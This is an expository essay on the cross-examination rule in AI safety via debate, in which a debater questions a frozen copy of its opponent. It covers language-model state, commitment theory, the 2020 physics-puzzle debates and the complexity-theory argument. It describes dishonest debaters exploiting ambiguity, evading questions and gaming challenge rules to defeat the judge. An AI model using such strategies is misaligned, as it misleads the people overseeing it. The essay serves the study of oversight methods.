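# Whether a frozen copy of an AI debater can answer for the live debater's claims

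## What the copy is asked to do, and what a language model's state consists of

In AI safety, debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue about a question before a weaker judge, who picks a winner. Some versions add cross-examination, in which a debater may question a frozen copy of its opponent and show the judge the reply as the opponent's own. The frozen copy has no access to anything said after the point in the debate at which it was frozen. The live debater is the current opponent, whose input includes everything said so far.

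Nobody can bring back a human debater as he or she was ten minutes ago, but doing this with a language model takes little more than some saved text and a second run. It is harder to decide whether the copy's reply counts as the live debater's. The copy and the live debater share only part of what produces an answer, so deciding requires knowing what the parts are and what the reply is for.

### The debate game

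Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum. In one example, the debaters are asked where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to rule on the point where the argument stops, rather than survey everything that bears on the choice. This approach depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues offer some evidence for the claim and say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

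*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate has made judges more accurate in experiments where the debaters had information the judges lacked. So far, this improvement has not carried over to experiments where the debaters had little or no such advantage.

A dishonest debater can defend a false claim by keeping it ambiguous. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, give a toy example in which the debater claims that there are five primes up to 10. (There are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7.) It splits the range at 5 and claims that two of the primes lie "between 5 and 10". If that includes 5, the claim about the two primes is true, but the halves overlap and the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the halves don't overlap, but the claim is false because only 7 is left. The debater wants to use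 whichever reading avoids the opponent's attack. An opponent who can first ask a frozen copy of the debater which reading it meant can rule out the other before choosing a line of attack.

### How a language model produces a statement

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. The numbers that define the network are its weights. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes a simple case, in which layers of small units pass their outputs to the next layer through connections of varying strength, and training repeatedly makes small changes to those strengths to lower the error. Its example is a credit-scoring network, which takes in an applicant's data and outputs a single number. A language model runs in a loop. The surrounding software uses the probabilities to pick the next word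 or part of a word, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The weights stay the same throughout, and every running copy of the model uses the same ones.

The context is the text that the network works from at any moment. For a debater, it includes the instructions ("defend the answer that there are five primes"), the transcript so far, and often private reasoning that the debater writes before its public statement. Neither the opponent nor the judge can read this reasoning.

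Picking the next piece usually involves chance, and engineers call this step sampling. A setting named temperature controls how much chance. If the network gives piece $i$ a score $z_i$, the probability of that piece at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a debater has to answer a question with "yes" or "no", and the scores for those answers are 2 and 1. It answers "yes" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. So the same weights with the same context can give "yes" on one run and "no" on the next without any error. The text produced on each run is a continuation of the context.

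To freeze a debater, then, somebody has to save:

- the weights, or a reliable record of which weights were in use;
- the visible transcript up to the chosen moment;
- the instructions, which may never appear in the transcript (a copy without them might simply answer that there are four primes);
- the private reasoning, if it was still in the context at that moment;
- the sampling settings, above all the temperature.

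Copying an ordinary language model requires saving only its weights and context. The software also keeps intermediate results in memory for speed, but it can recompute them from the weights and context. If the debater uses a search tool or keeps notes in an outside file, those need to be saved too. Saving the random numbers used to generate the original statement would allow the copy to reproduce it, but wouldn't help with a new question, because the new question changes the context and therefore the probabilities of the next words.

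Private reasoning is an item on the list that the live debater can lose. Suppose the debater writes "5 and 7, so two" to itself just before making its claim, and the software deletes such notes at the end of each turn. Two rounds later, a copy made at the moment of the claim still has the note and the live debater doesn't, so on this point the copy has better information about the claim than the debater that made it.

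### Snapshot copy, wiped copy, earlier checkpoint

There are two kinds of frozen copy, and both have the same weights as the live debater. A snapshot copy also has the exact context the debater had when it wrote the claim, while a wiped copy has had the earlier debate removed from its context. A checkpoint is the weights saved at one moment of training, so an earlier checkpoint has different weights.

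The example of the primes shows the difference. In round 1, the debater announces that it will treat any range as including its lower end. In round 2, it claims that two primes lie between 5 and 10. In round 3, the opponent objects that this counts 5 twice. Someone then asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

| Who gets the question | Weights | Round 1 convention in context? | Round 3 objection in context? |
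|---|---|---|---|
| Live debater | current | yes | yes |
| Snapshot copy | current | yes | no |
| Wiped copy | current | no | no |
| Earlier checkpoint | older | only if somebody supplies it | only if somebody supplies it |

The snapshot copy's context includes the convention and nothing that gives the copy a motive to drop it. The wiped copy has only the claim and the question, so it has to rely on how people generally use "between" and may well answer that 5 is not included. Removing the earlier debate loses the convention, but it also removes anything in it that could have tilted the answer. Barnes and Christiano use both kinds of copy. Their rule for cross-examination makes the copy "at the time when they wrote it", while their analysis of very long computations calls for a copy with "no context beyond the start of the game".

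An earlier checkpoint doesn't count as a frozen copy, because it computes different probabilities even when given the full transcript up to round 2. The difference may be slight or large, depending on how much training lies in between. Barnes and Christiano's informal outline describes questioning "a previous version of the other debater", which an engineer would normally take to mean older weights. Their example, the version after the end of the first round, shows that they mean a shorter context. The weights would normally stay fixed within one debate anyway, but they may change over longer periods. In the scheme that Buhl and colleagues sketch, training continues while the system is in use, so a claim may still stand after the weights that produced it have been replaced.

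Sharing weights is also not enough for one instance to answer for another. Buhl and colleagues imagine a single trained system deployed both as an adviser that answers developers' questions and cannot run code, and as a research agent inside a sealed data centre. It would be odd to settle what the agent meant by a line in its report by asking the adviser, unless the adviser had the agent's context as well.

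### What it takes to hold a speaker to a claim

In his book *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin built a small formal game of dialogue. *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton 2011) restates and extends it. Two players, White and Black, take turns. Each has a commitment store, a public list of the player's commitments that changes with every move. A statement enters a player's store when the player makes it, when the player agrees to it after the other player has made it, or when it clearly follows from other statements the player has made or agreed to. The move "No commitment A" removes statement A. A player asked "Why A?" must assert A again, give it up, or offer some B together with "if B then A". When a player's store contains both A and not-A, the other player may say "Resolve A", and the first must clarify his position on A.

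In this game, the dishonest debater's store contains "two primes lie between 5 and 10". The opponent asks why, and the debater offers 5 and 7. If it has also said that the two halves of the range don't overlap, and that 5 belongs to the lower half, the opponent can demand a resolution. But the store is a list of sentences, and until somebody asks, nothing on the list settles whether 5 falls inside the range. If a frozen copy then gives the answer, Hamblin's rules, as Walton restates them, don't specify whose store it goes into, because they are written for a game in which White is the same White from the first move to the last.

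An advantage of the rules is that they don't depend on what a player believes. Walton notes that a commitment may be a sign of belief but need not be one. In another article he asks whether commitment is a state of mind or something that others infer from what a participant says and does, and he places Hamblin with the second view. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether a machine-learning system can take a stand on a proposition or only represent it. A judge can keep a commitment store for an AI debater without settling this question, much as a chess server can declare a program checkmated.

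*Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro, 2018) compares two traditions on what a commitment requires of the speaker. According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, when one asserts something, one licenses others to assert it too and "commits oneself to justifying the original claim" when challenged. The speaker can respond to a challenge by supporting the claim, disarming the challenge, or retracting the claim, and the duty to justify it lasts until the speaker retracts it. Charles Peirce focused on penalties and modelled assertion on the affidavit, whose signer accepts bad consequences if the statement proves untrue.

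Shapiro argues that someone can be liable to a penalty without having a duty to give reasons. A detective who declares "I'll eat my hat if it turns out Smith isn't guilty" has accepted a penalty, yet it isn't clear that he owes anyone his evidence. He might just tell them to wait and see. The debate game has both a duty and a penalty, since debaters are expected to defend their claims when the opponent questions them, and the penalty is losing. Barnes and Christiano tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so convincing evidence that a debater has lied or made misleading statements should lose that debater the debate. A copy's reply that contradicts the live debater is evidence of this kind only if the copy and the live debater are one speaker, or if the rules say they are.

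### Predict, interpret, bind

To "answer for" a claim can mean three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A copy can predict, meaning it gives the answer the live debater would give to the same question. This is easy to test by asking both and comparing their replies. Because replies are sampled and can vary from one run to the next, a fair comparison needs many replies from each.

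A copy can INTERPRET a claim, which means that its reply settles what the claim meant when the debater made it. Testing this requires evidence of that meaning from a source other than the copy, such as a convention in the transcript or a line of private reasoning. The test also assumes that the claim had a definite meaning.

The copy's reply can also BIND, meaning that the judge may penalise the live debater for it. This requires a rule, so measurements of the model can't establish it alone, but they can help assess whether the rule is fair or useful.

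A copy may succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose that before making the claim challenged in the round 3 objection, the debater had written "5 and 7, so two" in its private reasoning. The snapshot copy, with that note and the round 1 convention in its context, replies that 5 is included. The live debater, now defending against the charge of double counting, replies that 5 is excluded. The copy has failed to predict the live debater's reply but has interpreted the claim correctly, since the note shows which two primes the debater had counted. The questioner was hoping for such a mismatch, because a copy that always matched the live debater would add little to asking the live debater directly.

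The wiped copy, by contrast, has neither the note nor the convention, so it follows ordinary usage and replies that 5 is excluded. This agrees with the live debater, so the copy predicts well, but it gets the meaning of the claim wrong. A rule could still make that reply binding, and in this case it would catch a dishonest debater, more or less by luck. But an honest debater that had announced the same convention, and had then subtracted the overlap to arrive at four primes, would receive the same penalty for a true claim.

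## The iceberg debate and the 2020 rule that a copy may be questioned

The rule that lets a debater question a frozen copy of its opponent came out of debates between people. In the second half of 2019, a team at the AI company OpenAI had people argue about physics puzzles in front of a judge who knew less physics than they did. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. As Barnes and Christiano explain in *Writeup*, the debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

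In the early debates, people wrote whatever they liked, and even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't decide reliably. The dishonest debater could ignore a question or pretend not to understand it. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if an iceberg's density varied throughout. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question.

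The team responded with a stricter format. Debaters broke their arguments into short claims, and each new round dealt with a single objection from the round before, so that the judge would end up ruling on something small. But each argument was limited to 250 characters, which can be too few to pin down a phrase with several meanings, so the dishonest debater could now exploit the ambiguity.

### An iceberg with air in it

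The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. In a debate about a similar iceberg, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

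Invented numbers help show the flaw in this argument. Suppose the iceberg contains 1,000 cm³ of ice with a mass of 920 g. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and a gram of water takes up 1 cm³, so 920 cm³ of the iceberg is below the waterline. Suppose 100 cm³ of that is the air bubble and 820 cm³ is ice. When the bubble opens, water replaces the air. The iceberg's weight barely changes, so 920 cm³ of it is still below the waterline, but all of that is now ice.

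| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before the air escapes | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase always raise the water? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 820 cm³ | 920 cm³ | yes | no |
| Ice and air | 920 cm³ | 920 cm³ | no | yes |

The argument needs a "yes" in both of the last two columns, and neither meaning has both. But the debater only has to defend one step at a time. If the opponent denies that the displacement increases, the debater can say it meant the ice. If the opponent denies that an increase would make the water spill over, the debater can say it meant the ice and the air together. Barnes and Christiano compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a more modest one when challenged.

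Anyone who saw both defences side by side would probably notice the switch, but the judge concentrates on the final round, which covers only one of the two steps. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that a judge who sees the phrase in one context can easily read it one way and miss the conflict with another context. The opponent has very few words in which to point out the switch, and the team found that this didn't work reliably. The judge can't simply penalise ambiguity either, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will also write ambiguous things. Besides the two meanings in the table, the phrase could also refer to the water that the ice displaces through its weight, which is 920 cm³ both before and after.

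### What the rule allows

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need and holding them to the list. She told Filan that this was hopeless, because a debate can branch in too many directions and an opponent would look for questions the list didn't cover. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge. This copy can answer questions as they come up, so nobody has to write the list.

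The rule in *Writeup* has these steps:

1. Instead of making an argument, a debater chooses an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it, using at most 200 characters.
2. The organisers of the debate create a copy of the debater who wrote the chosen text, as that debater was directly after writing it.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The examiner may ask the question a moderate number of times, for example ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
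5. The question and the chosen answer go into the transcript in place of an argument from the examiner, with a note of who was answering.

This makes the copy a snapshot copy. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time until the examiner shows a result. The examiner can therefore question the copy, use the reply to decide which step of the opponent's argument to attack, and then show the judge the reply. In a formal model of debate, the rule also lets a judge settle a wider range of problems, though the proof requires copies that cannot communicate.

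*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the same arrangement for a model that debates a copy of itself. At his second move, one debater, Bob, may question the other, Alice, as she was at her first move, and the judge can see her answers. Hubinger would also give the debaters tools for inspecting each other's internal workings at earlier points in the debate. If such tools were reliable, they might make it possible to check a copy's reply against those internal workings rather than against another reply.

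Debating contests between people also have cross-examination. In policy debate, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), each speaker gives two speeches, conducts one cross-examination and undergoes another. The speakers answer for themselves and can draw on whatever they have heard so far. Under the 2020 rule, a copy answers for the live debater. Barnes and Christiano treat the two as one speaker without arguing separately that they are. They do so even when the text in question is itself a copy's answer and the new copy is a copy of a copy.

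The rule also covers questions about whether a claim is true, such as Barnes and Christiano's example, "do you agree that C is true?" If the copy gives a non-committal answer, they say, the live debater shouldn't be able to rely on C later, because the examiner can show the judge that answer. They see an advantage in letting debaters make each other take positions before the main debate begins. But if the opponent has never mentioned C, the copy has no earlier claim to interpret, so its answer is a new claim that the live debater must answer for under the rule.

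Courts face a related situation when a witness's earlier statement differs from their testimony. Rule 613 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in 2024, generally gives the witness a chance to explain or deny the earlier statement before the other side introduces outside evidence of it. Under the debate rule, the live debater can object to the examiner's use of the copy's reply but can't explain the reply before the judge sees it. An explanation at that point could let the live debater choose a convenient meaning, which the rule is supposed to prevent. But unlike the witness, who made the earlier statement, the live debater never gave the copy's reply.

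### Three replies about the iceberg, and one about the primes

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only that of the ice. Barnes and Christiano consider three outcomes.

If the copy's most common answer is "only the ice", the honest debater accepts that the displacement increases and attacks the next step. With the numbers above, the ice below the waterline rises from 820 to 920 cm³, but this doesn't make the water spill over, because the total hasn't changed.

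If the most common answer is "ice and air", the honest debater disputes the description of what happens to the iceberg. Barnes and Christiano suggest pointing out that the air escapes rather than sinking lower in the water. On this reading, the claim that the displacement increases is also false, because it is 920 cm³ before and after.

The copy may also refuse to answer or reject both options. The honest debater then rephrases the question to address the copy's objection and, if this fails, shows the judge one of the copy's replies as evidence of evasion. This outcome is harder to assess than the other two, because "neither" can be a truthful answer. For example, a debater who meant the water displaced by the weight of the ice would be right to reject both descriptions. A judge who expects evasion could mistake this precise answer for a trick, particularly if the examiner shows only the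 refusal and leaves out a more helpful answer from another run.

The example of the primes follows the same pattern. In its full form, the dishonest debater first claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight, and the next round examines its claim that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater asks a copy what "between 5 and 10" means, "using '<', '>' and '='", and the copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then objects to the claim that this range contains two primes and shows the copy's reply as support. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected instead that 5 was counted twice.

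The request for symbols helps because an examiner who only asked what "between" meant could get back "from 5 to 10", which is no clearer. Many arguments have no such notation, and Barnes and Christiano work through only ambiguities that a single question can resolve. They hope the rule will help with worse ones but call their argument for this "hand-wavy". They also think some dishonest strategy may defeat the rule, probably by combining evasion with inconsistency.

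Knowing which step to attack helps little if the debate then moves to a different one. The 2020 rules didn't specify how to choose among the disputed objections, and the team let the dishonest debater choose, to test the format under unfavourable conditions. By 2021, Barnes was describing to Filan a different arrangement, in which a debater could give up a small part of its score to choose where the debate went next, and would get it back if this exposed a real error. An honest debater who has heard the copy's reply would have good reason to use this option.

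### Why the copy must predate the challenge

If the honest debater questioned the live debater instead, the live debater would by then know which step was under attack and could choose the meaning that protects it. The snapshot copy doesn't know which step is under attack. It can perhaps tell from the question that the honest debater has noticed two meanings of "displacement", but this doesn't help it decide which one to give. As Barnes put it to Filan, the copy can answer at random, in which case asking several times will produce a contradiction, or it can settle on one meaning. Then the honest debater can attack the step that fails under that meaning.

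This works even if the dishonest debater had no meaning in mind when it made the claim. Each of the two answers breaks one step of the argument, so the copy only has to give one of them, without knowing which step needs protection. In the terms of the previous section, catching this debater requires a reply that BINDS, even if it doesn't INTERPRET the claim correctly. An honest debater's copy must also INTERPRET correctly, because an honest argument may be sound under the meaning its author intended and unsound under another, and a copy that gives the wrong meaning will make the argument look like a mistake or a lie.

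Barnes and Christiano's team dealt with this by defining meaning in terms of the copy. In the comments on *Writeup*, a team member explained that a question means whatever a snapshot of the debater, saved when it asked the question, would say it means. Barnes told Filan that a debater's statement likewise means what its writer would have said it meant if asked "right after they wrote it, before they knew what else had transpired".

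Under this definition, a snapshot copy's clarification can't be wrong about what a claim means, because the clarification fixes the meaning. This is convenient for running a debate, but it differs from how people ordinarily talk about meaning. People can misdescribe what they meant a moment ago, and their notes can show it. Suppose a debater's private reasoning reads "5 and 7, so two", but its snapshot copy says that 5 is excluded. Ordinarily, the reasoning would count as evidence that the copy got the claim wrong, but under this definition the copy's answer would stand.

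The definition also needs to handle replies that vary from run to run. If the copy answers "only the ice" six times out of ten, the claim may have had that meaning, or it may have had no settled meaning. In the iceberg example, the most common answer determines the line of attack, but the rule lets the examiner show the judge a less common one.

An example in the comments shows another limit of the definition. The researcher Scott Garrabrant had suggested a way to get open-ended answers out of a yes-or-no debate. Someone who wanted advice about dinner could ask whether to eat whatever the debater considered the best choice. If the debater thinks potatoes are the best choice, a snapshot of the questioner wouldn't know whether this question is equivalent to "Should I eat potatoes tonight?", because the questioner didn't know what the debater thought. The member of the team proposed instead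 asking the snapshot whether the two questions would be equivalent if the debater thought potatoes were the right choice, which the snapshot could answer.

The team member was fairly comfortable with using snapshots to define the questions that debaters write during a debate, but less sure about the opening question, which a human writes and whose meaning might depend on things the human doesn't yet know. A debater's claim can also depend on things the debater doesn't know. If a debater refers to "the method my opponent used in round 1" without having understood the method, a snapshot copy can say which method the debater meant but may not be able to describe it.

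Honest debaters can also use one word or symbol in two ways. One commenter imagined an argument in which $x$ stands for 2 in one place and 4 in another, because the debater has squared it in between. Snapshot copies from those two moments would correctly give different values. The commenter thought the context would probably make this clear. If so, the judge needs to see which line each copy was asked about, since conflicting replies are weaker evidence of dishonesty when they come from different moments than when they are about the same line.

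### Replaying the debate

Barnes and Christiano report that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples. They used human debaters, who cannot be copied, so they describe two substitutes, each meant to create roughly the same incentives as copies would.

One substitute is to replay part of the debate. If the opponent answers a cross-examination question in a way the examiner didn't expect, the debate returns to the round the question was about. The opponent confirms the answer, and the debate resumes from there, with the examiner free to make different moves.

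In the primes example, A might attack the claim that two primes lie between 5 and 10, expecting B to exclude 5, but B includes it. They go back, B confirms that 5 is included, and A now attacks the double counting. B chose the meaning knowing A's first attack, so this version gives up the ignorance that made the snapshot copy useful. It compensates by letting A choose an attack again after B has answered.

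B could keep changing the answer, and a debater who expected to lose could keep sending the debate back. The method therefore depends on good faith, without which a debate could take exponentially long. It also works better if the debaters tell each other beforehand how they will answer, so that surprises are rare. If a debate reaches the end without a replay, each debater was able to predict the other's answer to every question they wanted to use. Barnes and Christiano treat this as equivalent to making the debaters commit to their answers.

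B answers for itself here, so we don't need to ask whether a copy is the same speaker. But the meaning B confirms in the replay may differ from what B originally meant. The confirmed answer binds B from then on, even if it misinterprets the original claim.

### A teammate in place of the copy

The other substitute uses two teams of two. A and B debate while their partners, A\* and B\*, wait outside. A and B can annotate their statements to explain what they mean, and each can read the other's annotations, but the judge can't. Suppose A asks in round 5 about something B said in round 2, and suspects that B's answer depends on what has happened since. A can then issue a challenge:

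1. B\* reads the debate and the annotations up to round 2 and answers the same question.
2. A\* reads the whole debate so far, along with both answers, without knowing which came from B and which from B\*.
3. A\* guesses which answer came from B\*. If the guess is right, A's team wins the debate.

The reasoning is that if B has adjusted the answer to suit the later debate, it should differ predictably from the answer of someone who hasn't seen that debate. B\*'s answer serves as a control. B's own answer remains in the debate and nobody attributes B\*'s words to B, so in this respect the team version requires less of the stand-in than the original rule requires of the copy.

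B\* is a different person from B, with different memories and perhaps a different understanding of physics. This needn't matter if the notes answer the question. If B wrote in round 2 that "between" excludes the lower end of a range, B\* can say so as well as B could, and A\* will have trouble telling their answers apart. If B wrote nothing about it, B\* must rely on ordinary usage or guess what B meant. A cautious debater therefore has a reason to write down what each phrase means.

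The same reasoning applies to a frozen copy of a model. If the transcript or retained notes contain the answer, a copy can report it reliably whether or not the copy and the live debater are one speaker, and a different model might do just as well. Sharing weights matters more when nobody wrote the answer down, because the copy can still produce the kind of answer the debater would have given at the time, whereas a human teammate can only try to imagine it.

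This is how the team version should work in principle. Barnes and Christiano write that they "haven't tested this method" and expect it to have problems, and the commenters soon found some.

One of them asked what happens if A\* guesses wrong, or if the two answers are identical or differ only in style. When the answers are indistinguishable, A\* will still be right half the time by chance. Suppose A has a probability $p$ of winning by argument alone. If a wrong guess costs nothing and the debate carries on, a groundless challenge raises A's probability of winning to

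$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}p$$

With $p = 0.3$, that is 65%. If a wrong guess loses the debate, a groundless challenge wins 50% of the time, which is still better than 30%. The commenter pointed out that even with this penalty, a dishonest team would want to challenge once its chances fell below one half. Another commenter called this a fatal flaw and said a groundless challenge should have only a tiny chance of succeeding.

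Cancelling the challenge when the answers are identical would remove the coin toss but leave another problem. A\* has to read the whole debate to guess, so the challenging team can share more information between its members than the other team can. A debater in trouble could issue a challenge mainly to brief their partner. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team might use it early so that the honest team couldn't.

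The second commenter proposed restricting challenges to yes-or-no questions, with A winning if B and B\* gave different answers. This would eliminate guessing and let A\* stay outside, available as an uninformed teammate if B later challenged A. A reply defended A\*'s role, arguing that a person can judge better than a mechanical comparison of words whether the difference between answers such as "dog" and "canine" matters. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, but the reply warned that they would also catch fewer kinds of trickery. The discussion then turned to other ways of exploiting yes-or-no questions, such as asking abstruse ones.

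Some of these problems are easier to handle with AI debaters. The organisers can make a new copy for each question and discard it afterwards, so no partner learns anything useful for later. The original rule also doesn't award a win for a correct guess. But two runs of the same copy can still word the same answer differently, and the judge has to recognise when they mean the same thing.

Another commenter objected that B\* might predict how the debate went after round 2 and give the answer that B would now find convenient. If B\* predicted correctly, the two answers would match and the challenge would fail, even though B had changed the meaning of the claim. This objection applies to AI debaters at least as strongly as to people.

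A snapshot copy may be able to guess the challenge, since it has the same weights as the live debater and the question may contain clues. The question "You say the displacement increases. Which displacement?" suggests that the examiner doubts the increase, and a copy that notices this will say it meant only the ice. The question in the iceberg example is better because it only offers the two meanings. Asking a copy from before the challenge is useful only if the examiner doesn't reveal the challenge.

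The commenter preferred that A question B directly, without going back, as soon as B seemed to be exploiting an ambiguity. If B's answer protected the step A was attacking, A would stop attacking that step and start on the other one. The commenter expected this to be more secure but slower. It also leaves no doubt about whose answer it is, since the live debater gives it. But if A asks late, B already knows which step is under attack, and if A asks early, A has to guess which phrases will matter. Having to guess resembles the problem that made Barnes give up on a complete list of claims. A frozen copy avoids it by letting A wait until a phrase matters before asking about it.

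## The proof that needs copies which cannot communicate

Barnes and Christiano had a theoretical reason for using copies as well as a practical one. Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. It can model debate mathematically by replacing the human judge with a program that must finish quickly. According to *Writeup*, cross-examination expands the range of problems such a judge can settle from a class called PSPACE to a class called NEXP. This gain requires the copy to answer without hearing from the live debater or any other copy.

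### Why isolation makes a debater easier to check

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computer runs. A typical example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves. The computer tries one line of play, records who wins, backs up a move and tries another. There may be an enormous number of lines, but the computer only has to store the current one. A debate with a short transcript is also a game with a limited number of moves, and Barnes and Christiano note that a backtracking search can therefore solve it with about as much memory as the transcript takes up. This means plain debate can't settle anything outside PSPACE.

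NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer could check, though the proofs may be exponentially long. A proof for a 100-symbol question could have $2^{100}$ steps, or about $10^{30}$. Most theorists believe that NEXP is strictly larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

*Constraint Logic*, which classifies games by how hard they are to solve, matches PSPACE to two-player games of limited length and NEXP to limited-length games between teams with hidden information. Cross-examination turns debate into a team game, because the copy plays for the same side as the live debater but doesn't know what the live debater knows. The backtracking search then fails because it picks the best reply separately for each line of play, whereas an isolated copy has to treat a question the same way on every line where it comes up. Planning the copy's replies would require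 a table with an entry for every possible question, and that table can be exponentially long.

Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved the classical result behind this idea in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. In their setting, machines with unlimited computing power, called provers, try to convince a fast verifier that can toss coins, and nobody argues the other side. With one prover, the verifier can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. With two provers that can't talk to each other, it can settle exactly those in NEXP. Babai and colleagues explain the difference by comparing a prover with an oracle, which is "a fixed function" that assigns an answer to every question in advance. Unlike an oracle, a lone prover can fit its later answers to the earlier questions.

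A verifier can use two isolated provers in place of a table that nobody could write out. It asks prover 1 all its questions, then asks prover 2 one of them, chosen at random. Prover 2 hears only that question, so its answer can't depend on the others, and its answers to all possible questions form a table. Prover 1 hears the whole series and may adapt its answers. But if it departs from the table on even one of 100 questions, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of noticing. If this happens in each of 1,000 rounds, the chance that the verifier never notices is at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. The provers may talk between rounds, but not during one.

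In cross-examination, the live debater acts as prover 1 and the frozen copy as prover 2. The opponent chooses which question to repeat, so the verifier doesn't have to choose one at random. Babai and colleagues mention an earlier result by Peterson and Reif that is closer to debate in this respect. It describes NEXP by a game in which two players who can't communicate face an opponent who can talk to both.

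### Finding one wrong step in a very long computation

Barnes and Christiano's example is a computation of $2^n$ steps. Its state, meaning everything in the machine's memory at one moment, is too large to fit in the transcript. The dishonest debater falsely claims that the computation starts in state A and ends in state C, and must also describe the state halfway through, B. If the run from A to C is wrong, at least one of its halves, A to B or B to C, must be wrong too, and the honest debater attacks the faulty half. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so in a computation of about a million steps, the dispute narrows to a single step after 20 rounds.

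This would work if the debater could give each state exactly. Exact states are too long to give, so it gives short descriptions, each of which matches many exact states. The honest debater can still find the faulty half in the first round. One exact middle state follows from A and a different one leads to C. The two differ in at least one bit, so asking for that bit shows which half to attack. In later rounds, the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be given only as short descriptions. Exponentially many exact states matching the middle description may follow from some state matching the start description, and exponentially many may lead to some state matching the end description, without any single one doing both. No reasonable number of questions to the live debater will then isolate the faulty half.

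With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy that has no context beyond the start of the game for any bit of any state. Barnes and Christiano consider the case in which the dishonest debater has a value $S_k$ "in mind" for the state at every step $k$. They define this by what the copy does. For every step $k$ and every bit $i$,

$$\Pr\big[\text{the copy says that bit } i \text{ of state } k \text{ is } S_k[i]\big] > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

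The values $S_k$ make up the fixed table. If the table begins with the correct starting state and ends with the false final state, at least one step must break the machine's rules. The honest debater knows the table, so it can steer the debate to such a step, as it could if its opponent had written down every state.

Suppose this is the step from state 500,000 to state 500,001, and the machine's rule is that bit 7 flips if bit 3 is 1. In the table, bit 3 is 1, so bit 7 should change from 0 to 1, but it stays 0. A single step involves few enough bits for the judge to read, so the live debater now has to state them. If it gives the values in the table, the judge sees that the step breaks the rule. If it says that bit 3 is 0, the step looks correct, but the honest debater can ask a copy for bit 3. The copy answers 1 more than half the time, so ten attempts will produce at least one 1 with a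 probability above 99.9%. The honest debater then shows the judge that answer next to the live debater's 0.

*Writeup* works through only this case and refers the reader to a separate document for the full proof. One commenter found that document hard to follow and asked for the theorem to be stated in standard terms.

### What the argument assumes

The argument rests on these assumptions:

- The copy's answers don't depend on anything that happened in the debate after the point at which it was frozen.
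- The copy has a majority answer to each question, and the majority stays the same whenever somebody asks.
- The honest debater knows what the copy would answer or, if the answers vary, how often it would give each one.

Software can guarantee the independence by leaving the later text out of the copy's context. The copy may still guess from the question why it is being asked, which could spoil the iceberg example but doesn't help the debater here. Any guess becomes part of the copy's entry for that question, and any table that starts with the right state and ends with the wrong one has a faulty step. The examiner must word the question the same way each time, since a clue in the wording could lead to a different entry.

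A copy can have a majority answer without having an answer "in mind". If it has to say 0 or 1, it will say one more often than the other unless there is an exact tie, even if the model hasn't worked out anything about state 500,000 and is close to guessing. A slim majority is enough to catch a dishonest debater but not to protect an honest one. If an honest debater's copy gives the right bit 99% of the time, ten attempts will include at least one wrong answer about 10% of the time, and a dishonest examiner may choose to show that one. The honest debater therefore needs copies that almost never make mistakes.

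Barnes and Christiano assume that the two debaters are copies of each other and so "know everything the other knows". A commenter objected that copies might sensibly use their computation on different things. If he raced a copy of himself, with each solving a separate puzzle, he would spend all his time on his own puzzle and wouldn't know what the copy knew about the other one, even if both could see both puzzles and each other's thoughts.

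A reply proposed sharing activations as well as weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text. The debaters would be two output stages on top of one network, or a single output stage run twice, so each could use whatever the network had already computed. The reply's writer admitted to "a fair amount of uncertainty" about this kind of detail, but thought this was smaller than the uncertainty about whether anything in this direction would work.

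Sharing activations could help the honest debater know what its live opponent has worked out. But the table consists of a frozen copy's answers, and a copy whose context no longer includes the debate computes different activations. The honest debater could learn part of the table by questioning copies, but it may need whole states to choose between two halves, and those states are larger than the transcript.

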